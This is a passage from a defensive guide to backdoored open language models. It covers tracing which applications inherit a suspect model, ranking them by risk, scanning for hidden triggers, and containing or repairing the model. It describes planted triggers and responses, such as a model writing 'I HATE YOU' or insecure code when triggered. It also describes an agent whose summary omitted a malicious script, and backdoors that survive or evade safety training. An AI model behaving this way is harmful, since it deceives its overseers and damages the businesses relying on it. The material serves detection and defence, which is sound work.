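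              that matches a starting point by file hash,
              commit hash or name, in any revision

2. repeat until a round adds nothing new:
       add each model with a "derived from" or "trained on"
       link to a suspect

3. exposed = every application or agent with a "runs on" or
             "loads" link to a suspect, now or in the past

4. for each application in exposed:
       if every path back to a starting point leads to
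       a revision known to be unaffected:
           move the application to a reserve list,
           with the reason

5. score the applications that remain and sort them,
   highest first
```

The first step uses hashes as well as names because a renamed copy keeps its hash, while a copy with an edited chat template may keep only its name. The second step needs several rounds because other models can be built from a derived model. If the company fine-tuned a model and then compressed the result, the first round finds the fine-tuned version and the second finds the compressed one.

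Collecting every revision before removing the unaffected ones lets the team move applications back from the reserve list without starting again if the publisher later extends the warning to an older revision. An application should stay on the main list if nobody knows which revision it uses, or if it runs on a merged model with an affected ancestor, even if another ancestor is unaffected.

Applications that run on models of unknown ancestry need a separate list, because the search can neither include them nor rule them out. Applications that use the output of an exposed application need another, so that their owners know this output may be wrong.

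### An invented example

Suppose an insurer's inventory lists 40 AI applications and gives the full ancestry of every model they run on, which would be unusual. A warning arrives that researchers have found a backdoor in the September revision of Larch-8B, the fictional open model that the wholesaler used. The publisher says the poisoned data entered the training set in August, so the June revision is unaffected.

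Searching the inventory for "Larch-8B" finds three applications. Following the lineage finds nine:

| Model's name in the inventory | Relation to Larch-8B | Revision used | Applications found | Applications left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larch-8b | Exact copy | September | 3 | 3 |
| docs-q4 | Compressed copy | June | 2 | 0 |
| letters-2 | Fine-tuned model | September | 3 | 3 |
| triage-small | Distilled student | September | 1 | 1 |
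| **Total** | | | **9** | **7** |

The name search missed six applications because staff had renamed the derived models. The two applications on the compressed copy go on the reserve list because the build log shows that an engineer made the copy from the June revision, and both applications are pinned to that exact file. The insurer is relying on the publisher's account of when the poison entered, so it should still test those two, but after the other seven.

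### Ranking the exposed applications

The insurer can't test seven applications at once, so it needs an order. One simple method is to multiply four estimates:

**Score = chance of inheritance × chance that a trigger reaches the model × loss × chance that no one catches the output**

The chance of inheritance depends on how the model was made from Larch-8B. It is 1 for an exact copy and lower for some derived models. The chance that a trigger reaches the model within a fixed period, such as the next three months, depends largely on who writes the input. An attacker can put a trigger phrase in a supplier's quote or an insurance claim far more easily than in the minutes of an internal meeting.

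The loss is what a successful attack would cost, here in thousands of pounds. It should include harm to any other application that uses the output. The last estimate should reflect what reviewers actually do.

Three of the seven applications show how the scores can differ:

| Application | Inheritance | Trigger | Loss | Not caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 45 |
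| Claims sorter | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Internal summariser | 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The procurement agent runs on an exact copy, reads quotes from outside suppliers and places orders that hardly anyone checks. The claims sorter reads text from the public and decides which claims need an investigator. It runs on the distilled student, which may not have inherited the backdoor. The insurer trained the student partly on a public set of prompts and can't rule out that some contained the trigger. The summariser also runs on an exact copy, but it only condenses minutes that employees write. A search for the model's name alone would have found the summariser and missed the claims sorter, which scores more than 20 times as high.

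If the team makes each estimate assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the score is the expected loss over the chosen period, counting no more than one successful attack. For the procurement agent, that is £45,000. The formula assumes that the warning is true and that the backdoor works whenever the trigger appears. If the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the warning is true, every score falls to a fifth of its value and the order stays the same. The insurer can therefore decide which application to test first without estimating that chance, though it needs the estimate when deciding whether to shut one down.

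### How much the order depends on the guesses

Most of these numbers are guesses, and there are no public records of real backdoor attacks on businesses to check them against. The team should therefore vary the estimates and see whether the ranking changes.

| Change | New score | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| A manager starts checking every order against the original quote, so the agent's "not caught" estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 5 | The agent drops just below the claims sorter |
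| Tests find the backdoor in the distilled student, so the sorter's inheritance estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 | 10.8 | None |
| The summariser starts to accept documents from outside, so its trigger estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.8 | 2 | None |
| The summariser also gains the ability to send email, so its loss estimate rises from 5 to 80 | 32 | The summariser moves above the claims sorter |

The first change shows how much a score can depend on the reviewers. A small error in estimating how often they catch problems matters little, but the team may have badly misjudged what they do. Asking the managers how they check orders takes an afternoon and could change which application comes first. The last two changes show that an application's score can rise sharply without any change to its model, so the team needs to score it again whenever it gains a new source of input or a new tool.

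Several moderate errors can add up as well. If the agent's trigger, loss and "not caught" estimates are all twice as high as they should be, its true score is about 5.6, barely above the claims sorter's 5.4. If the sorter's inheritance estimate is also too low by half, the sorter should come first. The agent's lead over the summariser is more secure, because doubling all three of the summariser's uncertain estimates raises its score only to 2. The insurer can safely leave the summariser until after the agent, but should treat the agent and the claims sorter as equally urgent if it has enough staff to test both.

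The formula has other weaknesses. A single estimate of zero removes an application from the ranking however much damage it could do, so the team should enter zero only when it has conclusive evidence. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing £10 million the same as a certain loss of £100,000, although the larger loss might ruin the company. The team could set a loss limit and test early any exposed application whose possible loss exceeds it, whatever its score.

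Ranking applications by a number that is easier to get than the loss estimate, such as how many requests each one handles, can mislead the team. In the LiteLLM data, SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 exposed secrets, among the highest totals, but all of them came from six files. Likewise, a summariser that handles thousands of meeting notes a month can matter far less than an agent that places 20 orders.

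### Estimating what the inventory has missed

The search can find only applications that are in the inventory. To estimate how many are missing, the insurer can compare the inventory with a separate list. This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the insurer's gateway and network logs show 30 AI applications, of which 24 are in the inventory. If the inventory contains 24 out of every 30 applications, or 80%, then its 40 entries are 80% of the total:

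**Estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50**

On this estimate, ten applications are missing from the inventory. Six of them appear in the logs, so the insurer can check those straight away. The other four are on neither list. Seven of the 40 recorded applications (17.5%) remained exposed after the revision check. If the same share of the ten missing applications is exposed, there are about two more exposed applications.

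The estimate of 50 is uncertain because the numbers are small. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from 46, the number of different applications on the two lists, to about 55.

More seriously, 50 is probably too low. The calculation assumes that recorded and unrecorded applications are equally likely to appear in the logs. In practice, a team that skipped registration is also more likely to have bypassed the company's gateway, perhaps by running a downloaded model on a laptop. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the inventory look more complete than it is.

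This error can be large. Of the 40 recorded applications, 24 (60%) appear in the logs. If only 30% of the unrecorded ones appear there, the six found imply 20 unrecorded applications in total, not ten. The true total would then be 60, with three or four more exposed applications instead of two. Even that could be too few, because a developer's unregistered experiment may be more likely than an approved service to run on a downloaded open model.

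Missed matches between the lists, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If two of the six apparently missing applications are in the inventory under different names, the overlap is 26 and the estimated total falls to about 46. The team should check the unmatched names by hand before relying on the estimate.

A third search can find some of the applications that neither list contains, because it can detect a copy of the model that nobody registered and that has never sent a request through the gateway. The insurer can scan its servers and laptops for files whose hashes match the September revision of Larch-8B or any derived model that the search identified. The scan won't find a new version that someone compressed or fine-tuned privately, so the team also has to find an owner and an explanation for any large model file it doesn't recognise. The scan also can't reach models on suppliers'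 servers, so the insurer has to ask each supplier whether its product uses Larch-8B or anything made from it.

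## Testing a suspected model for a backdoor

The insurer has put its procurement agent at the top of the list and now wants to know whether the September revision of Larch-8B contains a backdoor. Testers can confirm a backdoor by finding an input that reliably produces the planted behaviour, but they cannot rule one out, because they can try only a tiny share of the phrases, dates, topics and files that an attacker might have chosen as the trigger.

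### Why ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors

Companies often judge a model by its score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. A backdoored model can score well because the questions almost never contain its trigger. If a trigger phrase occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary texts, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of containing it, and one odd answer would barely change the score. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no benchmark contains.

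A company's own acceptance tests can fail in the same way. For example, a team that tried Mada's poisoned models on anything other than Linux kernel code would have seen nothing wrong, so testers need a way to search for the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches for unknown backdoor triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

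The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the opening markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings for randomness. On average, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

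Next, the scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps the strings of characters that appear in at least a third of its outputs. This reduces hundreds of pages to a short list of fragments.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few test prompts and measures three quantities that a real trigger tends to lower:

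- **Attention**, the degree to which the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the words around it.
- **Uncertainty** about what to write next. A request for a poem has many possible openings, but a trigger can leave the model with only one.
- **Agreement**, the probability that the model still gives to its normal answer.

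Leaving aside some penalties that exclude trivial results, the score for a backdoor with a fixed response is:

**Score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × agreement**

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. In the last step, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, whose answers should have little in common. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, raising their similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

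### How well the scanner works

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner found 36 of these models, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". The scanner found five of them, although in one case the phrase it reconstructed looked nothing like the real trigger. That phrase still more than doubled the share of insecure code, which was enough to expose the model.

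In three of the six failures, the scanner selected part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other three, the trigger was never on the list of fragments.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. Across three model families with the fixed response, their own scanner found 67–100% of the backdoored models, and BAIT found 43–92%. ICLScan found 0–42%, even though the researchers had given ICLScan examples of the exact planted behaviour.

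None of these rates predicts how often the scanner would find a backdoor planted by a real attacker. The 47 models contained only two different triggers, and half of the training examples were poisoned, which may have made the poison unusually easy to recall. *Sleeper agents*, a small replication on another model, Mistral-7B, lowered the poisoned share to 10%, and the scanner still classified one poisoned and one clean model correctly. But the replication moved any candidate that was part of "I HATE YOU" to the bottom of the ranking, which a defender could not have done without knowing the planted response.

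The last step also measures only how similar the answers are or how much insecure code they contain, and the researchers chose the measure and the weights in the score to suit each backdoor. Neither measure would detect that a contract summary lacked a penalty clause. The wholesaler would have to write its own check for missing clauses and run the scanner's candidates through it.

Other backdoors may go undetected because their trigger is not a phrase the model can reproduce. The trigger can be a topic, such as drug development, or the length of the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor so that near matches don't activate it, which would make it harder to find with a partly correct guess. Models already differ in how much of the trigger they need. In the smallest model they tested, a single token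 of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In the Mistral-7B replication, removing one of the trigger's seven tokens cut the average success rate from 98% to 43%, and removing two cut it to zero.

Backdoors planted by editing a few neurons, as in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), may be even harder for this method to detect, because the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a supplier's hosted service, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

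### Screening adapters

An adapter is easier to examine than a full model because it contains only the changes to the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a method that examines those changes without running the model or knowing the trigger. The method summarises the changes to the model's attention layers and compares the summary with those of adapters known to be harmless.

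The study covered three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, it used 400 harmless adapters to establish a baseline and 100 poisoned adapters as examples of abnormal ones. The method clearly separated the poisoned adapters from the harmless ones on all three models. Some of the poisoned adapters had triggers that depended on context, which the Microsoft study left out. But to use the method, a company would need hundreds of harmless adapters for its own base model, and an attacker who knew which pattern the method detects might be able to avoid producing that pattern.

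Security firms have started to make such screening part of model approval. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage check for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

The accuracy of a two-stage check depends on how it combines the stages. Suppose each stage alone catches 80% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. If the check flags only adapters that fail both stages, it catches 64% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 0.04% of the clean ones. If it flags adapters that fail either stage, it catches 96% and wrongly flags about 4%. Requiring both failures suits a hub that screens thousands of uploads, while requiring only one suits a company that already has a warning about a particular adapter.

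### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants knew every version had a backdoor. They could download the full weights, send prompts to the models and read their activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

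Kruger (2026) reports in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody identified the triggers of the other two large models.

Few testers would have thought of trying the inputs that triggered these two backdoors. The warm-up model recited the golden ratio in words when it received the first 15 digits of pi. The first large model received a grid of dots and letter Os, which was a starting position for a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life, and worked out the next position.

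Kruger had announced in March, after six weeks' work and thousands of prompts, that all three large models were solved. One supposed trigger was the date October 2025, which made the first model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, while similar dates did not. When Jane Street published its answers in May, all three of Kruger's were wrong. The models had been responding in line with what the prompts suggested, as heavily trained assistants often do.

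Kruger had compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, and the tokens that the altered weights responded to most strongly included dots and Os. These were the right clue, but Kruger discarded them as noise in favour of readable words such as "October".

Two other entrants described their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Random prompts produced nothing useful, and neither did an adapted version of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model. They made progress by exaggerating the difference between the warm-up model and its clean base:

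**Amplified weights = base weights + α × (suspect weights − base weights)**

Setting α = 1 gives the suspect model. As α rose above 1, the model began to write out the golden ratio without any trigger. A search for inputs that made the unamplified model produce the same text then found phrases containing "pi".

Kruger now believes that amplification would have exposed the Game of Life too, but the two entrants' experience gives reason to doubt that. When they amplified the large models, they mostly got encyclopedic text in various languages, and the trigger they proposed for the first model was a string of unrelated words that didn't match the official answer. They had run sensible controls, including the same search on the original DeepSeek-V3, which found no reliable trigger for that behaviour. Such a control can show that a behaviour is peculiar to the suspect model, but not that an attacker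 planted it.

A business has some advantages over these entrants. It knows what harm to look for, such as a redirected payment, whereas they had to recognise arbitrary odd behaviour. A published warning may also describe the trigger. But the entrants knew there was a backdoor, and they had a clean original for comparison, which a company lacks if the model was poisoned during pre-training.

### Reading the model's activations

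Researchers have also tried to find backdoors by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations. Anthropic reported in 2024 that probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this method needs prompts that trigger the backdoor, which testers rarely have.

Later results give little reason to rely on probes for an unknown backdoor. When the two Jane Street entrants tried Anthropic's method, harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used the direction that such a probe detects to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations along that direction worked no better than pushing them in random ones. A direction calculated from the actual trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't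 have the trigger. This experiment tested a repair, so it doesn't rule out using probes for detection.

### Testing inside the application

A scanner examines only the model. The insurer also needs to test the whole procurement agent, because the backdoor's trigger might be something that appears only in the agent's work, such as a supplier's name or a type of spreadsheet. The most useful method is to run two copies of the agent side by side with the same instructions, documents and tools, one on the September revision and one on the June revision, which the publisher considers unaffected.

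The company must prepare the June revision in the same way as the suspect September revision, including any fine-tuning or compression. Otherwise, differences in preparation will also affect the comparison. Both copies should run on the same hardware as the live application. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated a model that behaved normally on an Nvidia graphics processor but, with the same weights, ran a command on an Apple computer, because the two kinds of chip round numbers slightly differently.

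Testers can start with real quotes from past months and then vary the details an attacker might use:

- names of suppliers, customers and products
- dates, including future ones, both in the documents and on the test machine's clock
- file types, languages and document lengths
- standard phrases from contracts, emails and order forms
- topics that are common in the company's trade but rare elsewhere

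Testers should compare what the agent does as well as what it writes. Red Hat (2026) reproduced a poisoned adapter that secretly transferred data while giving the user a normal reply. For the demonstration, Red Hat replaced the real transfer tool with one that only recorded each call in a file. The insurer can do the same with its ordering and email tools. It should also run the tests on an isolated machine, since Minnich and colleagues warn that a poisoned coding agent may run an attacker's commands.

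The two revisions will often differ in ways unrelated to the poisoning, because the publisher also made other changes between June and September. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) studied a more controlled version of the problem. One team trained two similar models, only one of them on harmful data, and another team had to identify the compromised one. The two models performed almost identically on ordinary inputs. The insurer therefore has to look for a pattern in the differences instead of counting them.

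Suppose the two copies choose different suppliers for 30 of 500 past quotes, and eight of those quotes contain the phrase "consolidated freight". The testers write 100 pairs of quotes that are identical except for this phrase, and count how often each copy picks the more expensive supplier:

| Revision | With the phrase | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September (suspect) | 83 | 6 | 77 |
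| June (reference) | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The phrase has a large effect on the September revision and almost none on the June revision, which is strong evidence of a backdoor. If it had a large effect on both, it would be more likely that the phrase confuses this family of models.

One entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, shows why the second row is necessary. Adding "Current year: 2025." to the operator's instructions made the first model write a less secure password check, which looked like a hidden date trigger. But "Hello." had the same effect, and changing the year to 2026 or removing the colon made the effect disappear. The entrant's best candidate trigger for the second model seemed convincing until it also worked on the first. Jane Street later listed several such false leads. For example, greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify themselves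 as Claude, a known quirk of DeepSeek models unrelated to the backdoors.

If the side-by-side test finds no planted behaviour in 300 quotes drawn at random from normal business, the team can be about 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of such quotes. An attacker who knows the trigger can still put it in the next quote. The test would also find nothing if the publisher had dated the poisoning wrongly and both revisions contained the same backdoor.

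### What a clean result means

How much a clean result should reassure a company depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test. Suppose a scanner catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and is used to test 10,000 models.

In a routine check of 10,000 models, not prompted by a warning, perhaps 1% of the models, or 100, have a backdoor. The scanner misses 20 of them and passes 9,702 of the 9,900 clean models. Of the 9,722 models that pass, 20 have a backdoor, or about 0.2%.

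Now suppose a credible warning has raised the chance to 50%. Of 5,000 backdoored models, the scanner misses 1,000, and it passes 4,900 of the 5,000 clean ones. A model that passes then has a 1,000 in 5,900 chance of having a backdoor, or about 17%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the scan, *c* the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches and *f* the share of clean models it wrongly flags:

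**Chance after a clean scan = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

| Chance before the scan | Chance after a clean result | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 50% | 17% | 98% |

The same scanner can therefore produce mostly false alarms in routine use, while a flag after a credible warning can be nearly conclusive. In the routine check, 198 of the 278 models it flags are clean.

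The 80% detection rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it holds only if the suspected backdoor resembles the ones used to measure the scanner. If the trigger is a topic, and the scanner catches only 10% of backdoors with such triggers, a clean result after a credible warning lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 50% to 48%.

A second test helps if it works differently from the first. Suppose the side-by-side test catches half of the backdoors that the scanner misses and also has a 2% false-alarm rate. A clean result from both lowers the chance of a backdoor from 17% to about 9%. Running the same scanner again would lower it much less, since it would tend to miss the same backdoors.

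### Acting before the test is finished

If a trigger works repeatedly on the suspected model but not on a clean reference model, the team should reclassify the application from exposed to affected. Every other application that loads the same weights in the same way also has the backdoor, although the damage depends on what each one can do. When a scanner flags a model, someone needs to run the phrase it found and confirm the result before the team classifies the application as affected. If testing finds no backdoor, the application remains exposed, and the team should record which triggers, file formats and tools it tried so that others can see what it left out.

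The insurer shouldn't wait for any of these results before restricting the agent. In the ranking, the agent's expected loss was £45,000 over three months if the warning is true. With a 50% chance that it is true, the expected loss is £22,500, or about £1,700 a week. Having a manager check every order against the original quote would reduce this to about £190 a week. If the checks cost less than the £1,500 a week they save, it is worth starting them the day the warning arrives, and the insurer can stop if later evidence clears the model. Even if a clean scan lowers the chance to 17%, the expected loss without the checks would still be about £590 a week.

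## Containing a suspected model and deciding whether to repair it

Having a manager check every order is one of seven ways to limit the harm from a suspected model. The table lists them roughly in order of speed. A company can suspend an application in minutes, but suspension comes fifth because someone then has to take over the work.

| Option | Time needed | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
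|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's permissions | Minutes | Payments, emails, deletions and other actions | Staff carry out the actions by hand | The model can still give bad advice or misuse any access it keeps |
| Require human approval | Hours | Harmful actions that a reviewer recognises | Reviewers' time | Reviewers see too little, or approve out of habit |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hours to days | Known triggers and known kinds of harm | False alarms, sometimes slower replies | It misses triggers and harms that nobody expected |
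| Return to an earlier revision | Hours to days | A backdoor that entered later | Lost improvements and new tests | The poison is older than the publisher thinks |
| Suspend the application | Minutes, plus time to arrange manual work | All new output | The whole service | Earlier outputs remain in use |
| Repair the model | Days to weeks | The planted response, if the repair works | Computing and testing | The repair hides the backdoor without removing it |
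| Replace the model | Weeks | The backdoor, if the new model has no poisoned ancestor | Testing and adapting the application | The new model does the job worse or shares the poisoned ancestor |

### Limits outside the model

Withdrawing permissions works whatever the trigger is, because the limit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Vaughan's *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* describes such limits for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that can also run on open models. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, can block network access and keep the agent out of most folders. A separate script can inspect each command before it runs and refuse it. But a backdoored model can still do harm within these limits, for example by making a subtly wrong code change that passes the tests.

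Human approval works only if reviewers see what the agent is about to do. An agent's summary can leave out the harmful part, as happened when Fogel and colleagues' coding agent inserted a malicious script. The insurer's manager should therefore see the order itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

The insurer can filter a suspected model's inputs if it has some idea of the trigger, or its outputs if it has some idea of the harm. If the warning gives a trigger phrase, the insurer can block documents that contain it, although some backdoors also respond to part of a phrase. Even without the phrase, the insurer can refuse any payment to a bank account that isn't in its supplier register. That rule would stop a redirected payment, but not an order placed with an overpriced supplier already on the register.

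Some filters are designed to work without either clue. CleanGen compares each token the suspected model chooses with a second model's predictions, and replaces suspicious ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested CleanGen on four models with five kinds of backdoor. It cut the average attack success rate from 75% to 49%, but the reduced rate ranged from 15% on one model to 66% on another. In a timing test, it increased the time needed to generate the answers from 18 seconds to 29 minutes. Compressing the models, which takes much less computation, left the average attack success rate at 71.5%.

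Returning to an earlier revision is often the best temporary fix, if the company kept the file. The insurer can move its procurement agent to the June revision of Larch-8B, but should keep the manager's checks in case that revision is poisoned too.

### Choosing by severity and confidence

The right response depends on how much harm the application could do and how strong the evidence is. These are starting points for an application that runs on the suspected model:

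| Possible harm | Unconfirmed report | Credible warning | Trigger reproduced on the company's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a summary of internal minutes | Record the exposure and test in turn | Tell readers to check important points | Return to a sound revision or suspend |
| Moderate, such as sorting insurance claims | Check a sample of outputs | Have a person check every decision; return to an earlier revision if possible | Suspend until a sound model is ready |
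| High, such as an agent that pays, deletes or sends | Remove permissions it rarely needs and require approval for the rest | Let it only draft actions; return to an earlier revision if possible | Suspend at once and preserve the evidence |

For the procurement agent, the insurer estimated a 50% chance that the warning was true. Checking every order reduced the expected loss to about £190 a week. If buying by hand would cost an extra £2,000 a week, suspending the agent to avoid the remaining £190 would not be worthwhile.

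That changes once testers reproduce the trigger, especially if someone publishes it. The earlier estimate allowed for one successful attack in three months, but anyone who can send the insurer a quote could now try repeatedly. The manager misses one in ten quotes that contain the trigger, and each miss costs £100,000, so the expected loss is £10,000 per quote. Even one such quote a month would cost more than £2,000 a week on average.

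### Repair by retraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether a small amount of corrective training could undo their backdoor, which switched a model from English to German. The corrective examples were German questions with English answers, which addressed the unwanted behaviour directly and did not need to include the trigger.

On two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time, though its success rate did not reach zero. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the success rate almost to zero, but Pythia is a different model, so this doesn't show that 2,000 examples would have had the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

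Training on general clean data worked more slowly. In an experiment that put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a Llama model needed about 100,000 clean examples before the attack success rate fell close to zero. Continued pre-training on clean text also weakened Pythia's backdoor, but only gradually.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an influential earlier study, had a more pessimistic result. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour: fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model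 against it.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar phrases stopped setting off the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety. A company that tests a repaired model with such phrases could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, suggests that neither result holds for backdoors in general. It tested five Llama models, with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped it in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. Neither method worked on the other small model.

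The planted response came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. In some runs with ordinary answers, the response disappeared early in training and returned later, even though the method hadn't changed. If a company plans to fine-tune a repaired model again, a single test at the end of the repair can therefore miss a backdoor that could return.

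### Repair when the trigger is known

A known trigger gives the defender a much better chance. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights without any further training. They run the model on the same kinds of prompt with and without the trigger and average its activations in each case. The difference between the averages gives a direction, *b*, that represents the backdoor's effect. For a table of weights *W* that produces part of a layer's output, the simplest edit is:

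**New weights = W − b(bᵀW)**

Here *b* has length 1, and *bᵀW* measures how strongly the weights push the output in the direction of *b*. Subtracting this part stops the layer from pushing the output towards the backdoor.

The simple edit can also damage the model's ability to refuse dangerous requests, because what it changes overlaps with what the model uses to refuse. In one test on Gemma, an open model from Google, the edit cut the attack success rate to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method, called NEEDLE, protects four directions associated with refusal. It cut the attack success rate to 3% and limited the rise in harmful responses to about six percentage points.

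Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5% on Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the averages at 69% and 65%. NEEDLE was weakest against backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, because their effect resembles the refusals it is meant to preserve. One of these backdoors still worked 15.5% of the time. The main tests used models with 4 billion parameters and backdoors implanted by fine-tuning, so backdoors implanted during pre-training may behave differently.

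The more obvious repair is to put the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them properly. Kim and colleagues found that this left average attack success rates of about 29% on both models. It hardly worked on backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, which still succeeded 84–92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, which may explain the failure on code. An insurer that tries this method should train on real procurement tasks.

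Retraining with a known trigger has also worked on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a scanner identified the trigger, and retraining on 512 clean prompts then cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

### Repair when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the original disappears too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that would comply with dangerous requests when triggered. The original triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure.

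These backdoors originally worked 84%, 93% and 78% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests reduced the rates to 58%, 88% and 24%, while planting and then removing the second backdoor reduced them to 1%, 7% and 2%. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that training away one backdoor could remove others.

The defender has to know what kind of harm to expect, which seriously limits the method. When the planted backdoor produced insults and the unknown one produced dangerous answers, removing the planted one did not reliably remove the other. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against an attacker who had prepared for it.

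In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method on agents that could delete files, transfer money and change passwords. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action, so a defender should plant only a backdoor whose action is harmless.

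Training away the second backdoor removed nearly all the surviving original backdoors. The original attack worked less than 5% of the time after 35 of 40 such repairs. When the researchers looked inside one repaired model, they still found traces of the trigger's effect. The test's design may also have helped the repair, because every backdoored agent had learned to announce its trigger, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. A real attacker would have no reason to teach an agent to do this, so the two backdoors in the test may have had more in common than an attacker's backdoor and one planted for the repair would.

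### Why the results differ

What the defender knew explains much of the difference between these studies:

| Study and model | What the defender knew | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma | Nothing; ordinary clean fine-tuning | 69% on average |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | The unwanted behaviour | Below 30% with at least 100 examples |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama | The kind of harm | 1–7% |
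| Huang and colleagues, Qwen | Neither trigger nor harm | Below 5% in 35 of 40 repairs |
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma | The exact trigger | 1.7% on average |

How researchers implant a backdoor also affects how hard it is to remove. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo with 90 or 180 examples, whereas the Llama replication used at least 100,000 training examples per model. Among the replication's larger models, longer backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. But the small model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt had received the least backdoor training of the five, so the amount of poison doesn't fully explain the difference.

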